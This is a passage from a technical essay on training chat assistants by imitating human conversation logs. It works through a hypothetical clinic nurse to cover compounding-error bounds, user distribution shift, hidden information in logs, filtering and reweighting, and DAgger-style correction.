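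| Turns outside the recorded histories, at 2% per turn | 10 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the per-turn rate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Half of strayed conversations return each turn | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| One in ten returns each turn | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| No way back | 1.04 | 12.8 |
| Upper limit from Wang and colleagues, rewards from 0 to 1 | 1.1 | 16.4 |
| Upper limit from Ross and Bagnell | 2 | 32 |

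If conversations never return after going outside, one that is four times as long spends about 12 times as many turns outside. The number would be 16 times as large if it grew with the square of the length, but it grows more slowly because each conversation can leave only once. After several hundred turns, nearly every conversation would be outside, so each further turn would add about one more turn outside.

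Quadratic growth also depends on counting every turn. If only the last reply matters, as with the clinic's final advice, the number to use is the probability of being outside at the end. It is 18% after 10 turns and 55% after 40, so it grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of turns.

### What it takes to recover

After a few messages, the exact wording of almost every conversation is new, so "outside the recorded histories" cannot refer to exact wording. A detour also stays in the transcript even after the assistant has dealt with it. Wang and colleagues' Δ compares complete histories, so it can never shrink as the conversation continues. To include recovery in the estimate, the developer has to choose which differences matter for the next reply. In the clinic, these could be differences in the facts the patient has given so far. A conversation would then return to the recorded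 histories when the assistant obtains a fact that the patient had left out.

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that accounts for recovery. Let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong reply if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. Let p′ be the copy's error rate on the histories that the copy itself reaches. The total extra cost is then at most u × H × p′.

To see why, imagine that the assistant starts every conversation and the nurse takes over after k turns. Moving the handover one turn later adds one reply by the assistant. That reply is wrong with average probability p′, and a wrong reply adds at most u to the total loss because the nurse repairs the damage. Moving the handover from the start of the conversation to its end takes H of these steps, so the extra loss is at most H × p′ × u. With u = 2 and p′ = 2%, that is 1.6 over 40 turns. If the nurse can't repair the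 damage, u may be as large as H, and the limit again grows with the square of the conversation's length.

The assistant does not automatically learn the nurse's skill at recovering. Suppose a patient skips the question about allergies. The nurse would ask again, so u is small. But if patients always answered her the first time, her logs contain no examples of asking again, and the assistant may go straight on to its advice. Its error rate p′ on such histories could be far above the 2% measured on the logs. To measure p′, the developer needs to collect conversations with the assistant and ask the nurse what she would have written in them. A training method called DAgger uses the same data.

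The *WildChat* sample that Shaikh and colleagues labelled gives some indirect evidence of how quickly real conversations recover. In it, 30% of user messages that followed a correction or restatement were themselves corrections or restatements. If users sent these messages exactly when a conversation had strayed, about 70% of strayed conversations would recover each turn. But some users stop correcting an assistant because they have given up on it, so the true rate could be lower.

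### When the users change

So far, users have followed the same response rule whoever replied. The second theorem of Wang and colleagues keeps the policy fixed and compares real users with simulated ones. Let δᵢ be the distance between the two groups' next messages at turn i, averaged over the histories and replies that occur with real users. Since the policy is the same, only the users' messages add new differences, and the recurrence becomes

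Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + δₜ

The difference in total reward is at most R_max times the sum of (H − i) × δᵢ.

Wang and colleagues apply their theorem only to real and simulated users, but their proof doesn't rely on one group being a program. The theorem therefore also applies with the assistant's users in place of the real users and the demonstrator's users in place of the simulated ones.

The proof assumes that all conversations begin with the same history. In the clinic, that history has to be the welcome message, so that the patient's opening message counts as the first response. Otherwise the sum leaves out the message in which patients omit two facts. A difference in the opening message also gets the largest weight, H, because every later reply builds on it.

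Suppose that 80% of patients give their temperature to a nurse who asks for it, and 75% give it to an assistant that asks in the same words. The two groups' responses differ by 0.05 for giving it and 0.05 for not giving it, a total distance of 0.10. If user responses differ by this much at every turn, then even if the assistant copies the nurse perfectly, about 2.4 turns of a 10-turn conversation will be outside the logs, and about 23.4 turns of a 40-turn conversation.

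The theorem's limit is higher than this 2.4-point loss. With R_max = 1 and δ = 0.10 at every turn, the limit for 10 turns is 0.10 × 55 = 5.5 points out of 10. Most of the gap arises because the distance δ is twice the 5% probability. If rewards cannot be negative, this factor of two can be dropped, and the limit falls to 2.75. The rest of the gap arises because the sum counts conversations that have already left as if they could leave again.

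The assistant may still do well on turns unlike any in the logs, because a language model also learns from other text. It may, for example, handle a short opening message well without having seen the nurse do so. If it handles half of the 2.4 unfamiliar turns as well as she would and loses the full point on the others, it loses 1.2 points. The calculation gives the number of turns for which the logs provide no guidance, but the developer can only find out how well the assistant handles those turns by testing it.

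For an imperfect copy, the two theorems together show that the total loss is at most R_max times the sum of (H − i) × (εᵢ + δᵢ). If each turn has a 2% chance of leaving the logs through the assistant's reply and an independent 5% chance through the user's message, and the conversation stays outside once it leaves, then on average about 3.1 of 10 turns are outside the logs.

The combination uses an intermediate case, in which the assistant answers patients who believe they are talking to the nurse. This is one of the four groups in the two-by-two test from the previous section. The reverse case, in which the nurse answers patients who believe they are talking to an assistant, would be less useful because the developer would have to measure the copy's deviation on conversations from that group, and the logs contain none.

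Estimating δ is difficult because two patients rarely write the same message, so nearly all messages would look different if the developer compared exact wording. Grouping messages, for example by which facts they contain, makes the comparison possible, but it can only reduce the measured distance. The estimate is reliable only if the groups capture everything that affects later replies and the quality of the advice. In the invented clinic, every patient gives the nurse six facts and the assistant four, so the distance is 2, the maximum, and every conversation with the assistant falls outside what the logs cover from the first message.

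### Three regimes

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, explain why plain copying often works despite the quadratic bound. They consider whether the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and whether the demonstrator visits every situation the learner will reach.

Spencer and colleagues call the regime easy when the learner can represent the demonstrator. With enough examples, the learner's error rate falls to zero, so there are no errors to compound. They found that several standard tests in imitation-learning research fall in this regime, and that behavioural cloning does very well on them. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence that copying will work on harder tasks.

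In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's behavior and also reaches situations that she never visits. Some error remains however many examples it is trained on, and the logs contain nothing from which it could learn to recover. In the worst case, the extra loss grows as H²p unless the developer can ask the demonstrator what she would do in those situations.

Spencer and colleagues call the case between these the Goldilocks regime. The learner still cannot represent the demonstrator, but the demonstrator occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach. Let C be the largest ratio, across situations, of how often the learner meets a situation to how often the demonstrator does. If the learner's error rate is p on the demonstrator's histories, it is at most C × p on its own. Putting this into the bound with recovery gives an extra cost of at most H × C × u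 × p. The quadratic bound still holds, so the extra cost is at most the smaller of the two bounds.

The new bound is an improvement only if C × u is less than H. With an error rate of 2%, 40 turns, u = 2 and C = 5, the limit is 8 instead of 32. With C = 20, it is 32 again. When C is finite, Spencer and colleagues can also correct for the shift by giving more weight to the demonstrator's rare examples, but this can't help where there are no examples.

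They speculate that the Goldilocks regime is fairly common in practice. Their main examples are robots and self-driving cars, which operate in the same physical world as the people they copy. In a conversation, however, users can raise C before the assistant has written anything. If four-fact opening messages made up 1% of the nurse's logs and 30% of the assistant's conversations, C would be at least 30. In the invented clinic, where the nurse never received such a message, C is infinite.

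Spencer and colleagues also describe how a copy can get stuck repeating its own past actions. A human driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. A copy that relies on this pattern may brake once by mistake and then keep braking. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to limited data or a limited learner, combined with the feedback from one action to the next, whereas other researchers had attributed it to the copy misidentifying the causes of the driver's actions.

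An assistant reads its own earlier replies, so something similar could happen in the clinic. Once the nurse has given her advice, she asks no more questions. If an assistant has learned this pattern and gives its advice too early, it may never go back to asking about allergies, even though it still lacks the answer.

### When plain copying avoids the quadratic cost

The bound H²p takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead work out how much worse than the demonstrator a copy can do when it is trained on n recorded conversations with the usual language-model loss. They assume at first that the demonstrator always gives the same reply to the same history.

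Their proof uses the probability that a conversation contains any disagreement. If R is the largest possible total reward for a conversation, a copy can lose at most R times this probability. The probability is the same whether we check the nurse's conversations for a reply the copy would have changed or the copy's conversations for a reply the nurse would have changed, because the two conversations are identical up to the first disagreement. The shift from her histories to the copy's therefore doesn't increase the possible loss.

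The probability that a conversation contains a disagreement falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded conversations, regardless of their length. Suppose that 18% of 10-turn conversations contain a disagreement, or 2% per turn. At the same rate, 55% of 40-turn conversations would contain one. To keep that figure at 18%, the copy needs a rate of about 0.5% per turn. Foster and colleagues' result implies that the same number of recorded conversations can be enough to reach this lower rate, since each longer conversation provides more turns to learn from.

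If the learner chooses among N candidate policies that include the demonstrator's, its expected loss is at most 8R × log(40N)/n with 95% probability, where R is the highest total reward a conversation can earn and n is the number of recorded conversations. With a million candidates and a reward of up to 1 per turn, guaranteeing a loss of at most one point takes about 1,400 conversations of 10 turns or 5,600 of 40 turns. The number needed grows by a factor of 4, where the older analysis implied 16. If the developer scores only the conversation as a whole, from 0 to 1, the number doesn't depend on length. A million candidates is a toy figure, and nobody knows the equivalent number for a large language model, so the formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows with length than for planning how many logs to collect.

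One of the conditions is that the number of candidates, N, must not grow with the number of turns, H. Language models meet it easily because they use the same parameters at every turn. If the learner had a separate policy for each turn, log N would grow with H, and with a reward at every turn the quadratic growth would return.

Learning is harder when the demonstrator varies her replies in ways that change the expected outcome. Foster and colleagues proved that, with a reward at every turn, learning from such a demonstrator can require a number of conversations that grows with H², even if the learner can consult her during training. If a nurse asks about allergies in twenty different ways that work equally well, the variation adds nothing to the loss, but it can add a lot if some nurses ask about allergies and others don't. When no single choice has more than a limited effect on the total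 reward, the required number of conversations again grows in proportion to H.

The most doubtful condition is that the learner can represent the demonstrator. A human agent may look at a customer's account while writing, but the log may contain only the chat. The assistant then lacks information that determined the reply, and no amount of training on the text will supply it. A small model that copies a much larger one may also be unable to reproduce all its choices.

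Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when this condition fails. They compared distributions over whole sequences using the Hellinger distance, which has a fixed maximum. Even when one available policy approximates the demonstrator well, next-token training can select another whose squared distance from her is larger by a factor proportional to sequence length. In the worst case, every method that sums a separate loss for each step has this problem, including methods that consult the demonstrator during training. Other methods avoid it in principle, but they require impractical amounts of computation.

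A later paper, *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026), uses a different measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a whole sequence, this is the model's average extra log loss compared with the demonstrator's own probabilities. By this measure, the error of the best available policy is not multiplied by a factor that depends on length, but the error from limited data still is.

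The two results are compatible, because a policy that gives almost no probability to one of the demonstrator's rare replies can have a small Hellinger distance and a very large divergence. Xu and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring only if some available policy has a small extra loss over the entire conversation. That loss is a sum over turns, so it cannot fall as conversations get longer.

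Foster and colleagues tested their predictions on tasks lasting 50 to 500 steps. They trained copies of two programs, one that makes a stick figure walk and one that plays an Atari game. The reward the copies lost, relative to the original's reward, hardly depended on the task's length, and in the Atari game it fell slightly as tasks got longer. For the stick figure, log loss on held-out data was also a good guide to the copy's reward.

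A test with text gave a less favourable result. A small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and another model of the same design learned to copy it. For a fixed number of examples, the copy did worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because closing more brackets requires a more complex policy. The size of the original model's weights, their rough measure of complexity, also increased with length.

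Longer consultations may also require a more complex policy than short ones. The bracket test is very different from a conversation because no second party responds to the model. In all these experiments, the copy also had the same design as the original, which guaranteed that it could represent the original's behavior.

Foster and colleagues conclude that consulting the demonstrator during training has a smaller advantage than earlier theory suggested, provided that the learner can represent her behavior and uses the same parameters at every turn. They also construct a case where consulting her helps enormously, because her first action is very hard to copy but her way of correcting a wrong one is easy. A learner that has only logs must master the first action, while one that can ask her what to do after a mistake only has to learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived,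 but something similar could happen if an assistant cannot match a nurse's skill at getting a full account at the start but can learn to ask for what is missing.

All of these guarantees assume that users respond to the copy by the same rule they follow with the demonstrator. They therefore do not cover the 2.4 of 10 turns that fall outside the logs when user responses differ by 5%.

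## Checking and repairing the logs before training

The guarantees for plain copying do not hold if the demonstrator's replies depended on information or tools that the assistant will not have. A developer can find many such replies by reading a sample of the logs before training, and should also find out which conversations were not logged.

### What the demonstrator knew

*Era by Eon* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that answer questions about an invented company. In one case, the company promised a customer a service credit (a discount for failing to provide the promised service) on a recorded call, but its customer database has no record of it. An agent that relies on the database wrongly answers that the company owes nothing. If an employee who remembered the call had answered the customer by chat, the log would show her granting a credit for no visible reason.

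Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied what happens when a copy cannot see something that guided the demonstrator. Their simplest task is like choosing among five levers, one of which is correct. The demonstrator knows which one, pulls it 80% of the time and otherwise pulls another at random. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but 30% of the signals are false. A copy could still find the correct lever by trying all five many times, and a copy trained on-policy did as well as the demonstrator. A copy trained only on the demonstrator's records picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so even after 2,000 pulls it was right in only a fifth of the trials.

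The demonstrator pulls the correct lever with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.05, so seeing her pull lever A multiplies the odds of A against any other lever by 16. A failure signal appears with probability 0.3 if A is correct and 0.7 if it isn't, which multiplies those odds by 0.43. Together, a pull and a failure multiply them by 6.9. This update is correct when the demonstrator made the pull, but the copy also makes it after its own random pull. After one failure, the copy gives A a 63% chance of being correct, when the true chance is below 10%. Most further failures make it even more certain.

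These copies calculated the probabilities exactly, so a language model may not get stuck in the same way. The outcome also changes abruptly with the rate of false signals. With this demonstrator, a failure counts against the lever only if that rate is below about 6%. A more careless demonstrator makes the copy more reliable, because her choices are weaker evidence about the correct lever.

Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed. The demonstrator knew that speed, but the copy was told only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a behavioural clone the last five steps of its history made it perform worse on average, although that history contained useful clues. Copies trained with DAgger, which collects the demonstrator's corrections to the copy's own behaviour, did not decline as sharply.

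*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one box contains a prize and another a frog. The demonstrator always opens the box with the prize because someone has told her where it is. A copy without this information opens a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize, because the demonstrator's box always did. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a policy must treat only what happens after its actions, not the actions themselves, as evidence about hidden facts. They also imagine a fast-food chatbot that offers cheeseburgers that aren't on the menu, and offers them again each time the customer corrects it.

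Suppose the nurse in the clinic had each patient's record on her screen and often wrote sentences like "since you are allergic to penicillin". A copy that can't see the records may write this to a patient who has no allergy. The sentence then becomes part of the conversation history. Because such sentences were always true in the nurse's logs, the copy may rely on the invented allergy in its later advice.

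### Facts the assistant cannot see

Even a perfect fit to the logs would produce these inventions. Suppose one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin, the nurse always mentions it, and nothing in the patients' messages reveals it. The copy with the lowest possible loss would mention the allergy to a random tenth of patients. It would be wrong about 90% of those patients and would fail to warn 90% of the patients who are allergic.

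Research on teaching language models new facts points to the same danger. According to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), models are slow to learn fine-tuning examples that contain facts new to them, and as they learn these examples, their tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) rises in proportion. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages what a model knew about earlier ones, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevents this. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that the effect of fine-tuning on hallucination is still debated. These experiments also concern facts that a model could in principle memorise, whereas memorising one patient's allergy does not help with the next patient.

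Public training data contain many unsupported replies too. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined standard datasets in which replies should be based on supplied information. More than 60% of the replies were hallucinated, and models trained on them hallucinated even more.

The developer can find replies that rely on information the assistant won't have by showing a reviewer only what the assistant will see. The reviewer marks every factual statement in the demonstrator's reply that neither the history nor an available record supports. For each one, the developer can add the missing record to the input, using the version that existed when the demonstrator replied, because the current version may contain the outcome of the conversation.

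If the record won't be available when the assistant is in use, the developer can rewrite the reply as a question or a statement that the assistant doesn't know. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this repair. It found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the replies given in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, so training the model to answer "I don't know" in those examples can change how it answers unfamiliar questions later. The developer can also mask the unsupported statement, as with users' messages.

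Some missing information is general enough to move into a document the assistant can search. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) uses a language model to extract questions and answers from call transcripts, leaving out personal information. This method would suit a rule about refunds but not a credit promised to one customer.

A hidden record can also influence a reply that states no facts. If the nurse skips the question about allergies because the answer is on her screen, a reviewer reading the log will find nothing false. The developer can train two small models to predict the nurse's next question, one with the record and one without. If the model with the record predicts clearly better on held-out logs, the assistant probably needs the record too.

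### Actions the assistant cannot complete

A human agent can truthfully write "I've sent your prescription to the pharmacy", but the same sentence is false when it comes from an assistant without access to the prescription system. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a rule for labelling such claims in chatbots' messages, which a developer could also apply to the demonstrator's replies. The rule covers claims to abilities the assistant lacks and promises it cannot plausibly keep, but excludes things the assistant can do, such as searching the internet. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) examined similar claims, but only in the models' outputs, so it doesn't measure harm to users.

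In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano argues that the problem goes beyond false promises. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot would imitate the person most closely by failing every time.

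| | Fast success | Slow success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| The robot that always fails | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A useful robot | 0% | 95% | 5% |

The robot that always fails does the same thing as the person in 5% of attempts, and the useful robot in only 0.25%. Christiano also mentions the Kullback–Leibler divergence, without specifying its direction. Averaged over the robot's behaviour, the divergence is 3.0 for the robot that always fails and infinite for any robot that sometimes stacks slowly, because the person never does. Fine-tuning averages over the person's behaviour instead, which makes the divergence infinite for both robots because neither can stack quickly, so it doesn't favour either.

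The conclusion holds again if the robot can occasionally stack quickly. Suppose it does so once in a thousand attempts and can't do so more often. Its loss is then −0.95 × log(0.001) − 0.05 × log(its probability of failure). Slow successes don't appear in this formula, so the robot lowers its loss by failing in all the other attempts.

The argument depends on treating fast and slow successes as different behaviours. If the training data recorded only whether the blocks were stacked, a slow success would match a fast one, and the best imitator would stack them slowly 95% of the time. The argument also assumes a limit on what the copy can do, and a language model has no such limit on the sentences it can write. The clinic's assistant could match the nurse's text perfectly without sending any prescriptions. For conversation logs, similarity to the demonstrator therefore does not measure whether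 the user gets what the demonstrator provided.

An imperfect copy of a good plan can then be worse than a modest plan. Suppose the nurse arranges for medicine to be ready the same day, which is worth 10 points to the patient. Telling the patient whom to phone is worth 6, and sending them to a pharmacy where nobody knows about the medicine is worth 0. Copying the nurse's plan is better on average than telling the patient whom to phone only if the assistant succeeds more than 60% of the time. If the plan has five steps and the assistant has a 90% chance of completing each one, it succeeds 59% of the time.

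For new demonstrations, Christiano suggests that the person operate the AI by remote control and produce outputs in the same format as the AI's. In the clinic, the nurse would use only the assistant's tools and write advice that makes sense given those tools. He expects it to be a smaller problem if the person has information the AI lacks, because the AI can predict the person's behaviour from whatever it can observe. But Ortega and colleagues show that this works when the AI only predicts the person and can fail once it acts in the person's place. The setup should therefore restrict what the demonstrator sees as well as what she can do.

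### Which conversations were kept

Companies may delete conversations that ended badly, moved to the telephone or involved a complaint. Suppose 800 patients contact the clinic with a simple problem and 200 with a difficult one. The nurse resolves 90% of the simple cases and 40% of the difficult ones, and the clinic keeps only the resolved conversations. Its logs then contain 720 simple cases and 80 difficult ones, so the share of difficult cases has fallen from 20% to 10%.

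If the clinic knows these rates, it can weight each simple conversation by 1/0.9 and each difficult one by 1/0.4, which restores the original mix. But the 120 difficult conversations in which the nurse failed are still missing, along with the patients' reactions to advice that didn't help. Keeping only successes also hides risks. If the nurse sometimes guesses and is right half the time, the logs contain only her correct guesses, and the assistant learns to guess.

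The recording procedure can make a model look better than it was. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2023), paid workers in the United States completed tasks with chatbots and rated each reply. If a worker wrote a better reply, the conversation continued as if the chatbot had given it. If the worker supplied a better search query or pointed out the relevant search result, the chatbot had to use it in its next reply. Without this help, the conversation might have stalled. Judges considered the task complete in 90.4% of conversations, but that figure reflects the workers' help as well as the chatbots' ability.

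A developer who receives old logs should ask how many conversations took place, what share was kept and who chose which to keep. Counts by outcome, topic and channel are enough to reveal a large difference between the kept conversations and the full set. If nobody recorded those counts, the developer can save every conversation for a few weeks and compare the results with the old logs.

### Removing or down-weighting bad replies

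Filtering removes whole conversations or masks single replies. If one reply contains an invented fact or an impossible promise, masking it preserves the rest of the conversation. Filtering by a general quality score is less precise, and the developer has to choose a cutoff.

Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, reduce the influence of doubtful examples during training instead of deleting them. The method groups examples by how deep into the conversation they go, because later replies are harder to predict. For each group, it keeps a running average μ and standard deviation σ of the loss. An example counts as unreliable if its loss l exceeds τ = μ + σ, and its weight then becomes

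w = exp(−(l − τ)/τ)

With an average loss of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 1.2. An example with a loss of 1.8 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with a loss of 2.4 gets 0.37. A minimum weight stops extreme examples from losing all influence, and unreliable examples do not update the running averages. If losses followed a normal distribution, about 16% of examples would exceed the threshold even if all of them were good.

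In one comparison, GPT-4 graded a 3-billion-parameter language model from 1 to 10 on three tests. One test used held-out conversations like the training data. The other two, MT-Bench and MT-Bench-Ext, are standard tests of multi-turn conversation. A filter kept the 75% of examples that another model scored highest for quality.

| | Held-out conversations | MT-Bench | MT-Bench-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|
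| Before fine-tuning | 8.20 | 7.13 | 6.64 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.99 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning after filtering | 7.99 | 7.15 | 6.68 |
| ReSURE | 8.26 | 7.29 | 6.76 |
| ReSURE after filtering | 8.28 | 7.58 | 7.35 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse, and filtering restored its scores on the two standard tests to about their original level. Combining the filter with ReSURE worked best. But the weights may contribute little to ReSURE's gains. When Du and colleagues switched them off and changed nothing else in their method, the scores were 8.20, 7.19 and 6.70. On MT-Bench-Ext, the weights therefore account for only 0.06 points of ReSURE's 0.77-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

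A high loss can also indicate a rare example that the assistant needs. If a few patients gave the nurse only four facts and she asked four questions, those replies would be unusual in her logs, and ReSURE might reduce their weight. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-represent minority styles. ReSURE can also miss the worst replies, because one like "I've sent your prescription" may be a stock phrase with a very low loss. The developer should inspect the down-weighted examples and exempt those that resemble the conversations the assistant is likely to have.

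### Adding other ways of writing

Users often write more tersely to a chatbot than to a person, so a developer can add terse messages to the training data. Zhang and Yu tested this on intent detection, which means choosing from a list what a customer wants. They took 13,000 opening messages from chats with human agents and had a language model rewrite them in two styles without changing their meaning. In the minimal style, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" The enriched style made messages more formal and varied.

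They fine-tuned a model on each version and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots. They report changes relative to a model trained on the original messages:

| Change to the data | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on minimal messages only | −2.6% |
| Train on enriched messages only | −1.8% |
| Train on originals and both rewritten versions | +2.9% |
| Train on originals, rewrite users' messages in use | −1.9% |

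Zhang and Yu credit the gain to variety, but the combined set was also three times as large as each of the others. A fairer test would give every model the same number of examples. The minimal messages may also exaggerate how differently people write to chatbots. They scored 15.8% below the originals on grammar, whereas customers' messages to human agents had scored only 5.3% above those to chatbots. Rewriting users' messages to resemble the training data failed when the model was in use, and such rewriting can remove clues to what users want.

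These experiments changed the style of messages but kept their content, so they don't address missing facts. The clinic could delete facts from patients' opening messages, but the nurse's recorded replies would no longer fit. If the clinic deletes a patient's mention of existing illnesses but keeps the nurse's next question, which is about medicines, the assistant learns to ask about medicines without first asking about illnesses. Someone therefore has to write a new reply that fits the edited message.

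### Learning from the next recorded history

In *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a copy on each recorded history, the reply to it and the history that followed. They aimed to match the copy's occupancy measure to the demonstrator's. This measure is the share of time a policy spends on each combination of history and reply, with later turns counting less. A second network compares the demonstrator's replies with those the copy would choose at the start of a conversation and at the next recorded history, so the copy can train without holding any conversations.

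Sun and colleagues had to add the ordinary copying loss, because the method trained badly without it. They tested the combination on four datasets, predicting labels for the demonstrator's actions, such as recommending a film, and not the wording of her replies. The accuracies in the first and second halves of conversations were:

| Dataset | Ordinary copying, first half | Ordinary copying, second half | New method, first half | New method, second half |
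|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspired | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| MultiWOZ 2.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| TGRec | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| DuRec | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

On the last three datasets, accuracy fell less with the new method. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the method reduces distribution shift. But every history in the test came from a recorded human conversation, so neither model had to continue from its own mistakes. Later turns may simply be harder to predict. The models also read at most the latest 512 tokens of a history, so they did not see the beginning of long conversations.

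The method may still be a better way to learn from few logs. It matched ordinary copying with 20% to 60% of the data, depending on the dataset. It also stayed ahead, though only slightly on DuRec, when Sun and colleagues added a standard protection against overfitting (learning accidental details of the training examples) to both models. They ran this test because other researchers had suggested that such gains come only from less overfitting.

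They also cite Ross and colleagues for the claim that information about the next history can reduce the growth of errors from quadratic to linear. However, the linear bound depends on the copy's error rate on histories it reaches itself, and it requires that mistakes be easy to repair. Adding the next recorded history to the training data doesn't guarantee a low error rate on those histories or make mistakes easy to repair.

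### Reweighting the logs

Importance weighting gives more weight to recorded conversations that the assistant would be more likely to have than the demonstrator. With π again standing for the assistant's policy and π′ for the demonstrator's, the weight of a conversation is

w = the product over all turns of π(reply | history) / π′(reply | history)

Suppose the nurse asks a follow-up question in 50% of her replies and the assistant would do so in 72%. A reply with a question gets a weight of 0.72/0.5 = 1.44, and a reply without one gets 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. Across the nurse's logs, the weights average 1 and their squares average about 1.2.

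Unequal weights make the data less informative, because a few conversations dominate the result. If the scores of individual conversations have variance σ² and are unrelated to the weights, their weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of w²)/(sum of w)². An unweighted average of m conversations has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of conversations:

m = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

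Since the weights average 1, the effective number of logs is approximately the actual number divided by the average of w². If the squared weight for each turn averages 1.2 regardless of what happened in earlier turns, the average of w² over H turns is 1.2 to the power H. For ten turns this is 6.2, which reduces 10,000 logs to an effective number of about 1,600. For twenty turns it is 38, and the effective number falls to about 260. For forty turns, the effective number is about 7.

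The developer also has to estimate π′, because nobody knows how likely a nurse would have been to write each reply. If the estimate makes every turn's weight 2% too high, the weight of a conversation is 22% too high after ten turns and 49% too high after twenty.

Even exact weights correct only for policy-induced shift. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of all the replies and all the users' messages. Dividing its probability with the assistant by its probability with the demonstrator removes the users' part only if users follow the same response rule with both. Otherwise, the correct weight contains a second product:

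the product over all turns of U(message | history) / U′(message | history)

where U is the response rule of the assistant's users and U′ that of the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's logs contain information about U′ but not about U.

An experiment on opening messages can supply part of U. Suppose openings with four facts make up 1% of those in the nurse's logs and 30% of those sent to the assistant. The developer can then give each logged conversation that opens with four facts a weight of 30, and every other conversation a weight of about 0.71. With these weights, 10,000 logs have an effective sample size of about 1,050. This corrects only the opening messages, and it requires some four-fact openings in the logs.

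### Replies nobody recorded

The assistant might ask patients which illnesses they have, a question the nurse never had to ask. The nurse's logs would be the same whether 90% of patients would answer or only 30%. Any method that uses only those logs must therefore produce the same assistant and the same estimate of its success in both cases, and that estimate will be wrong in at least one. A language model may guess sensibly from its earlier training, but filtering, weighting or rewriting the logs cannot show whether the guess is correct.

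New conversations can provide feedback on a chatbot's own replies. Xu, Ung and colleagues started with two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, whose dialogue training relied on conversations between people. Workers rated 33.2% of BlenderBot 2's replies and 49.3% of SeeKeR's as good. After training on workers' feedback from conversations with chatbots, the best versions reached 47.0% and 59.1%, respectively.

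These gains do not measure how much the shift from human conversations had hurt the assistant's performance. The new training data came from users' conversations with the assistant, but it also included ratings, better search queries and corrected replies. To separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of this feedback, the researchers would have had to collect the same feedback on conversations between people and train another version on that.

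## Training on corrections to the assistant's own conversations

The nurse's logs contain no examples of recovering from the assistant's mistakes. The clinic can create some by letting the assistant talk to patients and then asking the nurse what she would have written at each point.

### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, repeats this in rounds. In the simplest version that Ross and colleagues describe, the developer

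1. trains a first policy on the demonstrator's logs;
2. lets that policy hold a batch of conversations;
3. asks the demonstrator, for every reply the policy gave, what she would have written after the same history;
4. adds these histories and replies to all the data so far and trains a new policy on the whole set;
5. returns to step 2, and after the last round keeps whichever policy does best on validation data.

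The demonstrator's replies serve only as training targets. Users never see them, and each conversation continues from what the assistant actually wrote.

Suppose a patient in the clinic opens with four facts, and the assistant asks about medicines and allergies before giving advice. The nurse later keeps both questions but replaces the advice with a question about when the symptom began. After retraining, the assistant may ask that question too and then advise with seven facts. In the next round, the nurse replaces the advice with a question about existing illnesses. A model that generalises well might learn from the first correction to ask for everything that is missing. In the worst case, each missing question takes another round of correction and retraining, because the conversation ends once the assistant gives advice.

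Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which a program copied how a human player steered a kart on a track floating in space. Training on more of the human's laps did not help, since the laps were all similar and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, the plain copy often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its records never showed how to get free. DAgger collected the situations in which the copy was stuck. Both games respond the same way whoever holds the controls, which may not be true of patients.

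### Why the cost can grow linearly

The bound with recovery limits a copy's extra loss over H turns to at most u × H × p′, where u is the most loss that one wrong reply can add if the demonstrator then takes over, and p′ is the copy's error rate on the histories it reaches itself. DAgger aims to reduce p′ directly.

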